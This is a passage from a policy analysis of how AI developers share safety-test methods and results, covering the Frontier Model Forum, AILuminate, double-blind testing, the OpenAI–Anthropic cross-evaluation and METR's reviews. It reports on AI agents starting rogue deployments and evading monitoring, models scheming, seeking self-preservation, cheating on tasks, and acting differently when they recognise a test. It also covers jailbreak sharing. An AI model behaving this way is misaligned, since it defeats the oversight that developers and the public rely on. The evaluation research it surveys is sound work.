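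Other critics suspect the companies' motives. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an exemption that would let competitors coordinate a slower pace of development. About a week later, FTC chair Ferguson said, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Regulation could keep new competitors out, and the exemption would then let the established companies coordinate. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar view from the administration. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks.

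Ferguson's argument is strong when applied to a coordinated slowdown. The companies that gain most from keeping the current ranking of competitors would decide how fast everyone moves, which would be a problem even if their safety concerns were sincere. Amodei's supporters can reply that a company that slows down alone only lets a less careful one take the lead. That is a good reason to coordinate the pace, but a government could do so by law instead of leaving the decision to the companies.

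Nearly all of this criticism is about slowdowns. Ferguson spoke a week after Amodei called for one, and Law360 describes a bid for permission to coordinate one. The Chamber asked its panel about companies that slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. These sources give little reason to oppose exchanging test methods, and one of the Chamber's experts suggested that a standards organisation could address safety concerns under current law.

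The bill protects both information sharing and agreed delays, but Congress could treat them separately. The Law Reform Institute's draft of May 2025, which Felstead quotes, exempted only the exchange of information and assistance. Such a bill would not protect companies that want to pause together, but it would avoid the most serious objection.

### Sharing test methods under existing law

Companies can make their results comparable without waiting for Congress. They need to exchange the instructions for graders, the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards and perhaps some test questions. A competitor would not learn a product's launch date or price from any of these. If the companies use released models for their worked examples, they don't have to reveal anything about their unreleased ones.

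The companies should write down the purpose of the exchange and staff it with people who build tests, not people who set prices or plan launches. Each company should remain free to run other tests, including harder ones, because an agreement to test no further could repeat the carmakers' mistake. Smaller developers should be able to get the finished method on fair terms. If the project will last for months, the companies can sign a contract and file a notification under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which would rule out triple damages for the work the notification covers.

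Engineers also need to know when to stop a discussion. For example, a meeting about how to grade virology answers might turn to why one company needs the method by March. If the reason is a product launch, the others should say they don't want to know, and someone should record the objection in the minutes. A lawyer at the meeting would make this easier, as would an outside organisation that collects each company's information and passes on only what the others need.

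## Sharing findings and tests through an industry consortium

An industry consortium can pass assessment details between competitors without bringing their product teams together. The FMF, for example, gives six large developers a private channel for telling one another about dangers they have found. MLCommons, a non-profit that develops benchmarks, works with companies and researchers to build a shared safety test called AILuminate, and keeps half of the test's questions secret. The FMF's channel can help companies fix problems they have in common, but it does little to make their test results comparable. AILuminate produces comparable results, but only for a narrow part of AI safety.

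### What FMF members agreed to share

All of the FMF's members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after about a year of work on its scope and legal protections. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws in a model or its safeguards. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from.
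- **Threats:** attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission, including who might be behind them and what technical traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have used all three categories. It mentions security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and repositories of jailbreaks. A repository is more useful than a single warning because a company can use it to test every new version of its model. The FMF has also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose.

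The update gives no figures and doesn't say which company shared what. In May, the FMF added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but again gave no example.

The May statement comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting. Companies share information continuously and in several directions to prevent future harm. An incident report is a company's formal notice to an authority after a specific event, usually because a law requires it. The Forum thinks near misses and other minor events should generally be shared voluntarily. It warns that companies will hold back if joining an exchange can trigger a duty to report.

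That warning is reasonable, since engineers will describe a near miss more frankly if they don't expect a regulator to read the message. But the separation also benefits the companies, because a finding can stay in a channel that no regulator sees. The separation protects the public only if serious incidents still reach the authorities by the other route. The Frontier Model Forum told a US government workshop two days later that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting", so a company that has warned its competitors through the Forum must still check whether it has to report to the government.

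### Does the agreement cover assessment methods?

All three categories cover what a company might discover rather than how it tests. The brief also lists nine purposes for which members may use the information they receive. One is to inform evaluations, including automated benchmarks and red-teaming, as long as the aim is to find and reduce safety or security risks. A company that receives a jailbreak can therefore turn it into a test. But this rule covers how recipients use information and doesn't settle whether members can use the agreement to explain their own test methods.

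The table applies the published categories to some typical assessment details. The answers are an interpretation of the FMF's descriptions, and the agreement itself might settle some of the unclear cases.

| Assessment detail | Does the agreement cover it? |
|---|---|
| A trick that defeats the safeguards | Yes, as a vulnerability |
| Evidence that a model can help make a biological weapon | Yes, as a capability of concern |
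| The prompts and tools that drew out this capability | Probably, if other members need them to understand the finding |
| Test questions | Unclear, though the FMF has developed evaluation datasets through the agreement |
| Grading instructions, number of attempts and state of the safeguards | Unclear, because no category mentions them |
| Launch dates | No |

The unclear rows include most of the details companies would need to make their scores comparable. Members may not object in principle to sharing them, since the FMF's reporting tiers for biological tests would let other developers see elicitation methods. But a member can withhold its methods under a voluntary agreement, even one that covers them.

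The FMF has described the agreement several times but doesn't appear to have published the text, so outsiders can't tell how quickly members usually warn one another, whether a recipient may pass a warning to a government, or what happens to a company that uses the information to improve its products. They also can't tell whether members contribute equally or one company supplies most of the jailbreaks while the other five mainly read them.

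### The model-copying case

The best-documented use of the channel concerns distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers have many legitimate uses for it. But FMF executive director Meserole (2026) explains in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that the method transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards. He uses the term "adversarial distillation" for distillation on an industrial scale that violates the developer's terms of service.

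In February 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each published material on model copying. By April the three were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to copy their models, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

AI companies have a good reason to work together to detect copying of their models. In September, US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models through millions of requests. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI describes how these companies spread their requests over several providers and access routes to avoid detection at any one of them. Each American developer sees only the requests to its own models, so a pattern that looks ordinary to each of them might look suspicious in their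 combined records.

Even so, the FMF's members had made little progress by the summer. Meserole told Congress on June 4 that antitrust law had made the FMF take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). The members had not discussed how to counter it at all.

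This is consistent with the April report, which covered only detection. Antitrust law also helps explain why the members stopped at detection, since an agreement to cut off the same customers could look like a boycott. Meserole was speaking only for the FMF, so the companies may have discussed countermeasures elsewhere.

The case is weak evidence that competitors will share assessment methods. Copying threatens every member's business as well as public safety. Meserole testified that foreign models used to match American ones after 12 to 18 months but now do so after about four to six, and he suspects distillation is part of the reason. The members therefore had a strong commercial motive to cooperate, yet their lawyers still slowed them down. By contrast, they have a commercial motive to keep assessment methods secret.

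### How AILuminate works

MLCommons grew out of a community that began benchmarking the speed of AI systems in 2018. It developed AILuminate with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by a Singapore government agency. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a working group that anyone could join and that made design decisions, such as which hazards to test, by consensus. Employees of NVIDIA, Meta, Google and Google DeepMind co-wrote the paper with many academics and one member of the European Commission's AI Office. No author lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon as an employer, but people from all four have taken part in the working group, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

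The test covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, weapons of mass destruction, privacy violations and bad medical or legal advice. Testers send the model a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer, and the model replies once. A group of AI models trained for the purpose then judges whether the reply violates a written standard. People check a small share of these judgements.

Each language has about 24,000 prompts. MLCommons uses 12,000 as public practice prompts and keeps the other 12,000 private for the official test. Anyone can download a demonstration set of 1,200 practice prompts. Developers can use the practice prompts to find and fix weaknesses, while the private ones make it harder to earn a good grade by training on the test. The split could also help to show when a developer has fitted a model to the practice prompts, as would probably be the case if the model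 gave harmful answers to 1% of them but 4% of the private ones.

The grade depends on how often a model violates the standard compared with a reference system. MLCommons builds this reference from the two safest small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) it has tested. The last column below shows the thresholds if the reference gave a hypothetical 240 violating answers to 12,000 prompts.

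| Grade | Rule | Violating answers out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of answers | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half as many as the reference | 12 to 119 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | More than 720 |

"Good" therefore means about as safe as the best small open models, which may not be safe enough for a particular use. The grades are also broad. In this example, a model with 12 violations and one with 119 would both be "Very Good", although the second fails almost ten times as often. A customer who cares about one hazard, such as self-harm, should look at the separate grade for that hazard.

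### Which models have grades

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades 15 systems in English. Two Claude 3.5 models from Anthropic, one small Google model and one Microsoft model were "Very Good". OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B were "Good". Only OLMo 7B, a small open model, was "Poor", and no system was "Excellent". Of the six Frontier Model Forum members, only Amazon has no model on the list.

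MLCommons tested two models from the French company Mistral with and without a filter that checks their output, and labelled the results accordingly. Both models were rated "Fair" without the filter and "Good" with it, so a reader can attribute the improvement to the filter. Few company reports allow such a clear comparison.

The French results are less extensive. Mistral Large with its filter was graded "Very Good" in French and Google's Gemma 2 9B was graded "Good", but Gemma had the higher grade in English. Even with a common test, a buyer can't assume that a model that is safer than another in one language is also safer in a different language.

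The named English results are out of date. The newest model listed dates from November 2024, so a customer choosing between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would find neither. By May 2026, MLCommons had counted 109 benchmarked models across the AILuminate family, but its results don't name them all. For example, it removed the names from its trial results in Chinese because that version was still in development.

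The same policy applies to AILuminate's jailbreak test, which measures how much a model's safety declines under attack. As of June 2026, the test was still a draft that covered only open-weight models and withheld their names. This is a serious gap, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under normal conditions, but that safety fell in every model tested with jailbreaks. MLCommons is also developing a test for agents, which matters because the current one covers only a single reply.

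### Keeping the private prompts private

A test is hard to keep secret from the company that runs the model. Testing a commercial model normally means sending each prompt to the developer's computers, and the developer could store the prompts and train on them. Contracts and promises not to keep records reduce this risk, but outsiders have to trust the company to honour them. The developer could instead give the tester its model weights, but few companies would accept this.

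In August 2026, MLCommons took part in a pilot that avoided both risks. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased MLCommons prompts to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. The test ran inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the computer's operator. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the model's weights were hidden from AVERI, and the prompts and answers from Google. OpenMined, the non-profit that built the software, had tried the idea with Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024, but only on GPT-2, an old public model, using public test data.

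Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) argue in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that double-blind evaluation could be especially useful for sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity. It would also suit a consortium, since competitors could take the same test without seeing the questions. But a developer that can't read its model's answers can't easily challenge a grading error, so someone else would have to check the grading. The pilot also ran on Google's cloud service and needed Google's cooperation, so the method doesn't help with a company that refuses to take part.

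### Who is left out

The FMF's channel includes only its six members. The most obvious absence is SpaceXAI (xAI in older documents), which makes Grok. The US agencies list Grok among the models that Chinese companies copied, so at least one developer whose model was copied was outside the group sharing warnings about the copying. Mistral and smaller start-ups are also outside the group.

The FMF argues that a narrow exchange brings together the people who can fix a problem and maintains the trust that sharing requires. This is a good reason to limit who receives a working jailbreak, because each new recipient could leak it, but a weaker reason to keep the fix from other companies. An attacker who can't get past the safeguards of six well-informed companies can try a seventh, and a start-up with a small safety team probably needs the warning more than Google does. The FMF could share the fix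 widely while restricting the jailbreak. In February it announced plans to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, but in May it still described expansion as future work.

Anyone can join the AILuminate working group, but a company can keep its model out of the results. MLCommons lists three models, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that met the criteria for its French results but don't appear in them. The companies had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit their results, but the list doesn't show which company did what. NVIDIA is on the list even though Ghosh, the first author of the AILuminate paper, works there, so helping to write a common test doesn't commit a company to publishing its grade.

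If the companies that expect poor grades opt out, the published results make the industry look better than it is. MLCommons reduces this problem by naming the missing models, so customers can at least ask why they are missing. The FMF gives no comparable account of which members contribute to its exchange.

### What outsiders can check

Almost nobody outside the FMF can check whether its exchange works. The public knows only which categories of information members share, how they may use it, and that they say they have benefited. The FMF could also publish, without revealing anything dangerous, the number of warnings in each category, the usual delay between discovery and warning, and how often a second member found the same flaw in its own model. These figures would show how much members use the exchange.

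The exchange doesn't necessarily keep governments informed either. Meserole told Congress that new AI capabilities had surprised policymakers three times in three or four years, though experts had expected them each time. He wants stronger links between industry and government, and the FMF publishes briefs and technical reports. But his account suggests that specialists can share knowledge for a long time without it reaching the officials who need it.

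Outsiders can check AILuminate more thoroughly, though not completely. They can read the standard, try the practice prompts on any model they have access to, and see whether the published grade looks plausible. They can't rerun the official test, so they have to trust MLCommons to handle the private prompts properly. That includes keeping the prompts from employees of the companies it grades, some of whom help design the benchmark.

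The developers of AILuminate have been open about its weaknesses. *AILuminate* has a chapter on the benchmark's limitations. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes how the team behind an earlier version listed the ways it could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing these problems for version 1.0, and found many more over the following months. MLCommons warns that a good grade means only that the test found no critical weakness.

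### Whether results become comparable

The FMF agreement doesn't give members a common score. If all six members receive the same jailbreak, each can test it under its own conditions, so the success rates they measure wouldn't be comparable. The evaluation datasets the FMF has developed could change this, but only if members also agreed on test conditions and published the results.

AILuminate solves most of this problem by drawing every model's prompts from the same set, counting each reply once, and grading all replies with the same evaluator. With 12,000 prompts, chance affects the results much less than in a short test. If a model violates the standard 2% of the time, the 95% confidence interval extends about a quarter of a percentage point on either side.

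Errors by the evaluator are a bigger worry, because violations are rare. If the evaluator caught every violation but also wrongly flagged a hypothetical 1% of acceptable answers, a model that violates the standard 1% of the time would score about 2%, and one that does so 0.1% of the time would score about 1.1%. A tenfold difference in violation rates would appear less than twofold, and even a perfect model would miss the "Excellent" grade unless MLCommons corrected for the error. MLCommons lists evaluator errors among the main sources of uncertainty.

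AILuminate's main limit is that it tests whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests from users with little or moderate knowledge, but doesn't measure what the model could do without its safeguards. A model could outperform every expert on virology questions and still earn a high grade by refusing to discuss weapons. A government therefore can't use AILuminate to determine whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's latest model is more capable of helping a bioweapons programme. The VCT scores don't support that kind of comparison either.

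The two consortia could offset some of each other's weaknesses. The FMF's members have a growing stock of real jailbreaks, while MLCommons has a public grading system but only a draft jailbreak test. If the members let MLCommons add recent jailbreaks to a private test set, customers could see how well each company's safeguards resist current attacks, without anyone publishing the attacks. The members would have to agree to this, since MLCommons isn't part of their exchange. They would also have to accept named results, which MLCommons has so far avoided for jailbreaks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may prefer to work through the new standards body that The Information reports they are planning (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

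## Letting a competitor or an outside body run the tests

Companies can get comparable results without showing each other their methods if they all let the same tester run the same test. Each company gives the tester access to its model, and the tester keeps its prompts and grading rules private. AILuminate works this way for one narrow part of safety, testing models that are already on sale. Other testers have worked with unreleased models and read companies' internal documents, but they have had to accept conditions.

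### What the parties have to settle first

A company and a tester need to agree on five things before they start, and what they agree on largely determines how much the results are worth.

- Is the model already on sale? Testing a released model costs the company little, but the results come too late to affect the release.
- Are the safeguards on? A fair comparison needs the same setting for every company.
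- Can the tester read internal documents? A test shows only how the model behaved under the tester's conditions. The company's records can also show how staff use the model, how well the company monitors it and what has already gone wrong.
- Who decides what the tester publishes? If the company has a veto, readers can't tell whether silence means that nobody ran a test or that the result was bad.
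- Who can correct mistakes? The developer is often best placed to spot a broken grader, but it may also use a right of correction to soften the findings.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models, and in August they published the results simultaneously. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) reports on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compares them with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models used in ChatGPT at the time.

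OpenAI tested the Claude models through a public API, which any software developer can use, and left their reasoning on in most tests. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model because these would have interrupted the tests. They wanted to see what kinds of bad behaviour the models might attempt, not to measure the most harm they could do.

OpenAI's tests covered jailbreaks, instruction hierarchy (obeying the company that deploys a model over a user who contradicts it), hallucination (stating false information as fact), and scheming (deceiving people in pursuit of a goal).

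| Test | Main result | What limits the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores | Perfect scores can't rank models |
| Resisting users who contradict the deployer | The Claude models slightly outperformed o3 | OpenAI had designed the attacks against its own models |
| Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini | Grading errors caused most of the gap |
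| Avoiding hallucination | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less but hallucinated more | The models couldn't browse the web, and the better choice depends on the use |
| Avoiding scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates | Each model did especially well or badly on particular subsets |

For the second test, people at OpenAI looked for messages that would make particular models break their instructions, and OpenAI then replayed them to Claude. This gave Claude an advantage, because an attack that exploits a weakness in one model may miss a different weakness in another. Claude's narrow lead over o3 is therefore weak evidence that it resists such attacks better.

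The jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised forms, and scored the models on the most harmful 10% of attempts. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and found that the automated grader often misjudged models that declined politely or changed the subject. In one example, a landlord wanted help hiding a dislike of tenants with babies or disabilities. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria, such as credit history, and told the landlord to treat every applicant equally, but the grader marked it a failure.

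The grader made mistakes with every model, but more with Claude. If OpenAI had published the raw scores without reading the answers, it would have reported a weakness in its competitor's models that was mostly an error in its own test. A company should therefore see its model's answers, or at least a sample of them, before a competitor publishes a score.

OpenAI acknowledged that it could not compare the two companies' models exactly, because it knew its own far better and had different access to each company's models. It left out some tests because the companies structure developers' instructions differently, and it warned readers not to draw "sweeping claims" from the results.

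Anthropic published its half of the exercise on its *Alignment Science Blog*. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, the companies looked for problems including sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), self-preservation, help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests and oversight. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including giving detailed instructions for making drugs. In scenarios that the testers had deliberately made extreme, scheming rates averaged below 25% across the models, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*.

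Praise from a competitor is more credible than praise from a model's own developer, so Anthropic's findings gave OpenAI better evidence about o3 than its own tests could. Anthropic also tested for behaviour that OpenAI had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing. But the results appeared after OpenAI had launched GPT-5, too late to influence any release. Testing unreleased models would have been more useful for safety, but it would also have revealed to each company what its main competitor was about to sell, and that kind of exchange worries antitrust lawyers.

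OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and suggested that more standardised software would make future rounds easier. It is unclear whether the two companies have held another round. Anthropic later released Petri, a free tool in which AI agents create test situations for other models, so competitors can now run this type of test without an agreement. UK AISI built on Petri to simulate a coding agent at work inside an AI company, because models that recognise a test may change their behaviour.

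### Tests by government institutes

Government institutes don't sell models, so they have less reason than a competitor to make one look bad. In late 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and gave OpenAI their findings. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes separate tests of hacking, biology, and software and AI development. The institutes also tested earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic for comparison.

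The two institutes ranked the models differently on hacking. In the American institute's tests on 40 public challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best reference model solved 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately. On those at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, o1 solved 36% and the best reference model solved 46%.

Neither institute necessarily made a mistake, since they used different challenges and the gaps were small. The American figures work out to 18 challenges solved by o1 and 14 by the best reference model. o1 solved every challenge that any reference model did, so the two models differed on only four. If they were equally good, one of them would still solve all four and the other none one time in eight. US AISI and UK AISI warn that smaller differences may fall within the margin of error.

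The test version of o1 also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added ways for the model to recover from errors, but a version with better tool use might have scored higher. The American institute found o1 roughly level with the best reference models on multiple-choice biology questions, and better when it had specialist software. The British institute did not publish its biology results, so readers can't tell whether it agreed.

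The US institute is now called CAISI and the British one is now the AI Security Institute, and both still test frontier models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) drew on pre-release tests that the institute ran as recently as December.

### What institutes can tell one another

Several other countries have AI institutes but no frontier developers, so they depend heavily on what the American and British institutes pass on. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) discusses what the two institutes could safely share with an international network of such bodies. If they pass on too much, companies may stop cooperating with them, and an institute without legal powers may then lose access to models. A leak could also help a hostile state or a criminal.

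Thurnherr sorts information by asking whether it is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security.

| Category | Examples | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share with the network |
| "Gray area" | Detailed evaluation methods, results of tests once the model is on sale, forecasts of capabilities | Decide case by case |
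| "High trust" | Results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies | Keep from the network, but perhaps share with a close ally |

A test result moves to a less restricted category when the model goes on sale, because it is then less useful to competitors. Detailed methods stay in the gray area because the techniques that draw out a dangerous ability in a test could also help someone misuse it. An institute that received only the "no brainers" would know which models to test and roughly how, but would often know too little to reproduce another institute's score. Even the software around a model can reverse a ranking, as ARC-AGI-3 showed.

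Companies can also gain from this kind of sharing, because when institutes agree on standards, a developer doesn't have to satisfy different expectations in every country. But Thurnherr warns that too much agreement could lead to a research "monoculture", in which nobody checks a result with a different method. The two hacking tests of o1 show why some duplication is useful, since readers with only one of them might have trusted its ranking too much.

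The categories also depend on institutes needing companies' goodwill. If governments gain the power to demand information, they will have less reason to stay on good terms with companies, although information could still leak.

### One outside tester for four companies

In early 2026, Google and Meta joined OpenAI and Anthropic in a larger exercise run by METR, an outside non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. Between February 16 and March 16, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission.

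Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public details METR could reveal. In the public version, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust against security measures and monitoring.

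In this exercise, METR applied one process to four companies in the same month, which is much of what a fair comparison needs. But it deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant to its conclusions. Readers learn about the risk across the group but not which company has the weakest monitoring, even though a common tester can have comparable evidence on each company.

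METR explains that it depends on good working relationships with companies, so it let any company leave without public notice until that company had approved the use of its information. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. If a company with poor results had left, the public report would have made the industry look safer than it was.

The companies gave up some control. They could remove their own non-public information but could not block the industry-level report, and they saw a draft a week before publication. METR considers this arrangement a meaningful improvement on earlier ones, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

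### What METR learned from Anthropic's private evidence

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout their behaviour without anyone noticing. It also expects its safeguards to prevent catastrophic harm from most milder forms of misalignment.

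Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was indeed low as of July 2026. Their main reason, which will weaken as models improve, was that the models' capabilities were limited, rather than that alignment training or safeguards had worked.

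The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This attestation is useful because readers learn from it that the withheld examples would make the monitoring look weaker, without seeing the examples themselves. Anthropic may have had a good security reason to withhold them, since details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But the public was left with too favourable an impression, and only someone who had read the internal version could correct it. The public still can't judge how much weaker the monitoring was than it had seemed.

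Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR had much more access for a second project, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

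Here, too, the private version of Anthropic's report contained more doubt than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as significant but less than a doubling. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two.

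METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

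A competitor therefore learned METR's conclusion but little about how Anthropic works. This is a reasonable arrangement between companies, but the public has to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR found open to several interpretations.

The terms of METR's work changed considerably over the year, as four of its 2026 publications show:

| Publication | What METR could use | What the company could do to the text |
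|---|---|---|
| Report on four companies, May | Internal models and non-public information | Redact its own non-public information, or leave silently |
| Summary of tests on Mythos 5.1, September | The model for 10 business days, plus information from Anthropic | Review and edit the text, with METR approving the final version |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact the review |
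| Research speed-up assessment, November | The private risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information, while METR disclosed the redactions |

A reader who sees only that "METR reviewed" a model can't tell which of these arrangements applied. A short statement of access and editing rights, like those METR now puts at the top of its reports, is therefore as important as the conclusion.

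### What a public table of scores could show

Testers need much less cooperation from companies if they test only models already on the market. Suppose an outside tester ran three such models through the same 25 scenarios and published results showing that the first cheated on its tasks in 1% of runs, the second in 4% and the third in 60%.

The largest gap, between 1% and 60%, would be informative because chance could hardly explain it unless the test had very few runs, and a small change in the set-up probably wouldn't remove it. A company could omit a result like 60% from its own model report, but not from the tester's table.

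The order of the two best models would be less certain. If every run were independent, the tester would need slightly more than 200 runs of each model for a 95% interval around the gap between 1% and 4% to exclude zero. Runs of the same scenario are rarely independent, because a model that finds a shortcut once will often find it again. If the 25 scenarios carry equal weight, a model that always cheats in one and never in the rest will score 4%, the same as a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. Scores for each scenario would show customers whether they could avoid the problem by keeping the model away from one kind of task, or whether it could cheat on anything.

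A common test also can't measure how often a model cheats in ordinary work, because testers choose scenarios that make cheating tempting. A model may behave better if it recognises the test, and developers may train their next models on similar scenarios once the table starts to affect sales. A low cheating rate doesn't mean that a model is safe in other ways, because an agent could follow every rule of a task and still help a user plan a cyberattack.

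### How far to trust an outside tester

The most serious weakness of outside testing is that companies can usually end it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing "employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke.

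Gyges points to METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similarly close ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. The comparison with bank supervisors is also weak, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

Dependence hasn't prevented METR from criticising Anthropic. Besides its October findings, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that an earlier report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. But METR has admitted holding back some unflattering claims from its report on the four companies. It seems willing to say that a company's evidence is poor, but it is harder to know what would happen if METR thought a company should cancel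 a profitable release. A legal duty to hire auditors, with an independent body to certify them, would make it harder for a company to get rid of a critical one.

A tester that takes no fee from a company can still depend on it for access. METR (2026) reports in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1* that it did this work under an unpaid agreement. It based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, along with background information about earlier models. METR had access to the model for 10 business days and ran only a few tests of its own.

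Expert review of a company's scores is useful, but it doesn't make them comparable with a competitor's, because the company still chose how to run those 212 benchmarks. Short access also leaves testers less time to find the best prompts and tools, so a low score from a 10-day test is poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The 30-day government review that a recent executive order requests would help if testers could use the whole period.

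Testers can be as secretive as the companies they test. They have good reasons to hide their questions, but a secret test is hard to challenge, as the grading errors in OpenAI's jailbreak test suggest. A tester could show each company its own model's answers to a few questions it plans to retire. It could also follow the reporting rules it expects developers to follow, by publishing the model version, the state of the safeguards, the number of runs and how it checked its grader. Neither step would help anyone cheat on the remaining questions.

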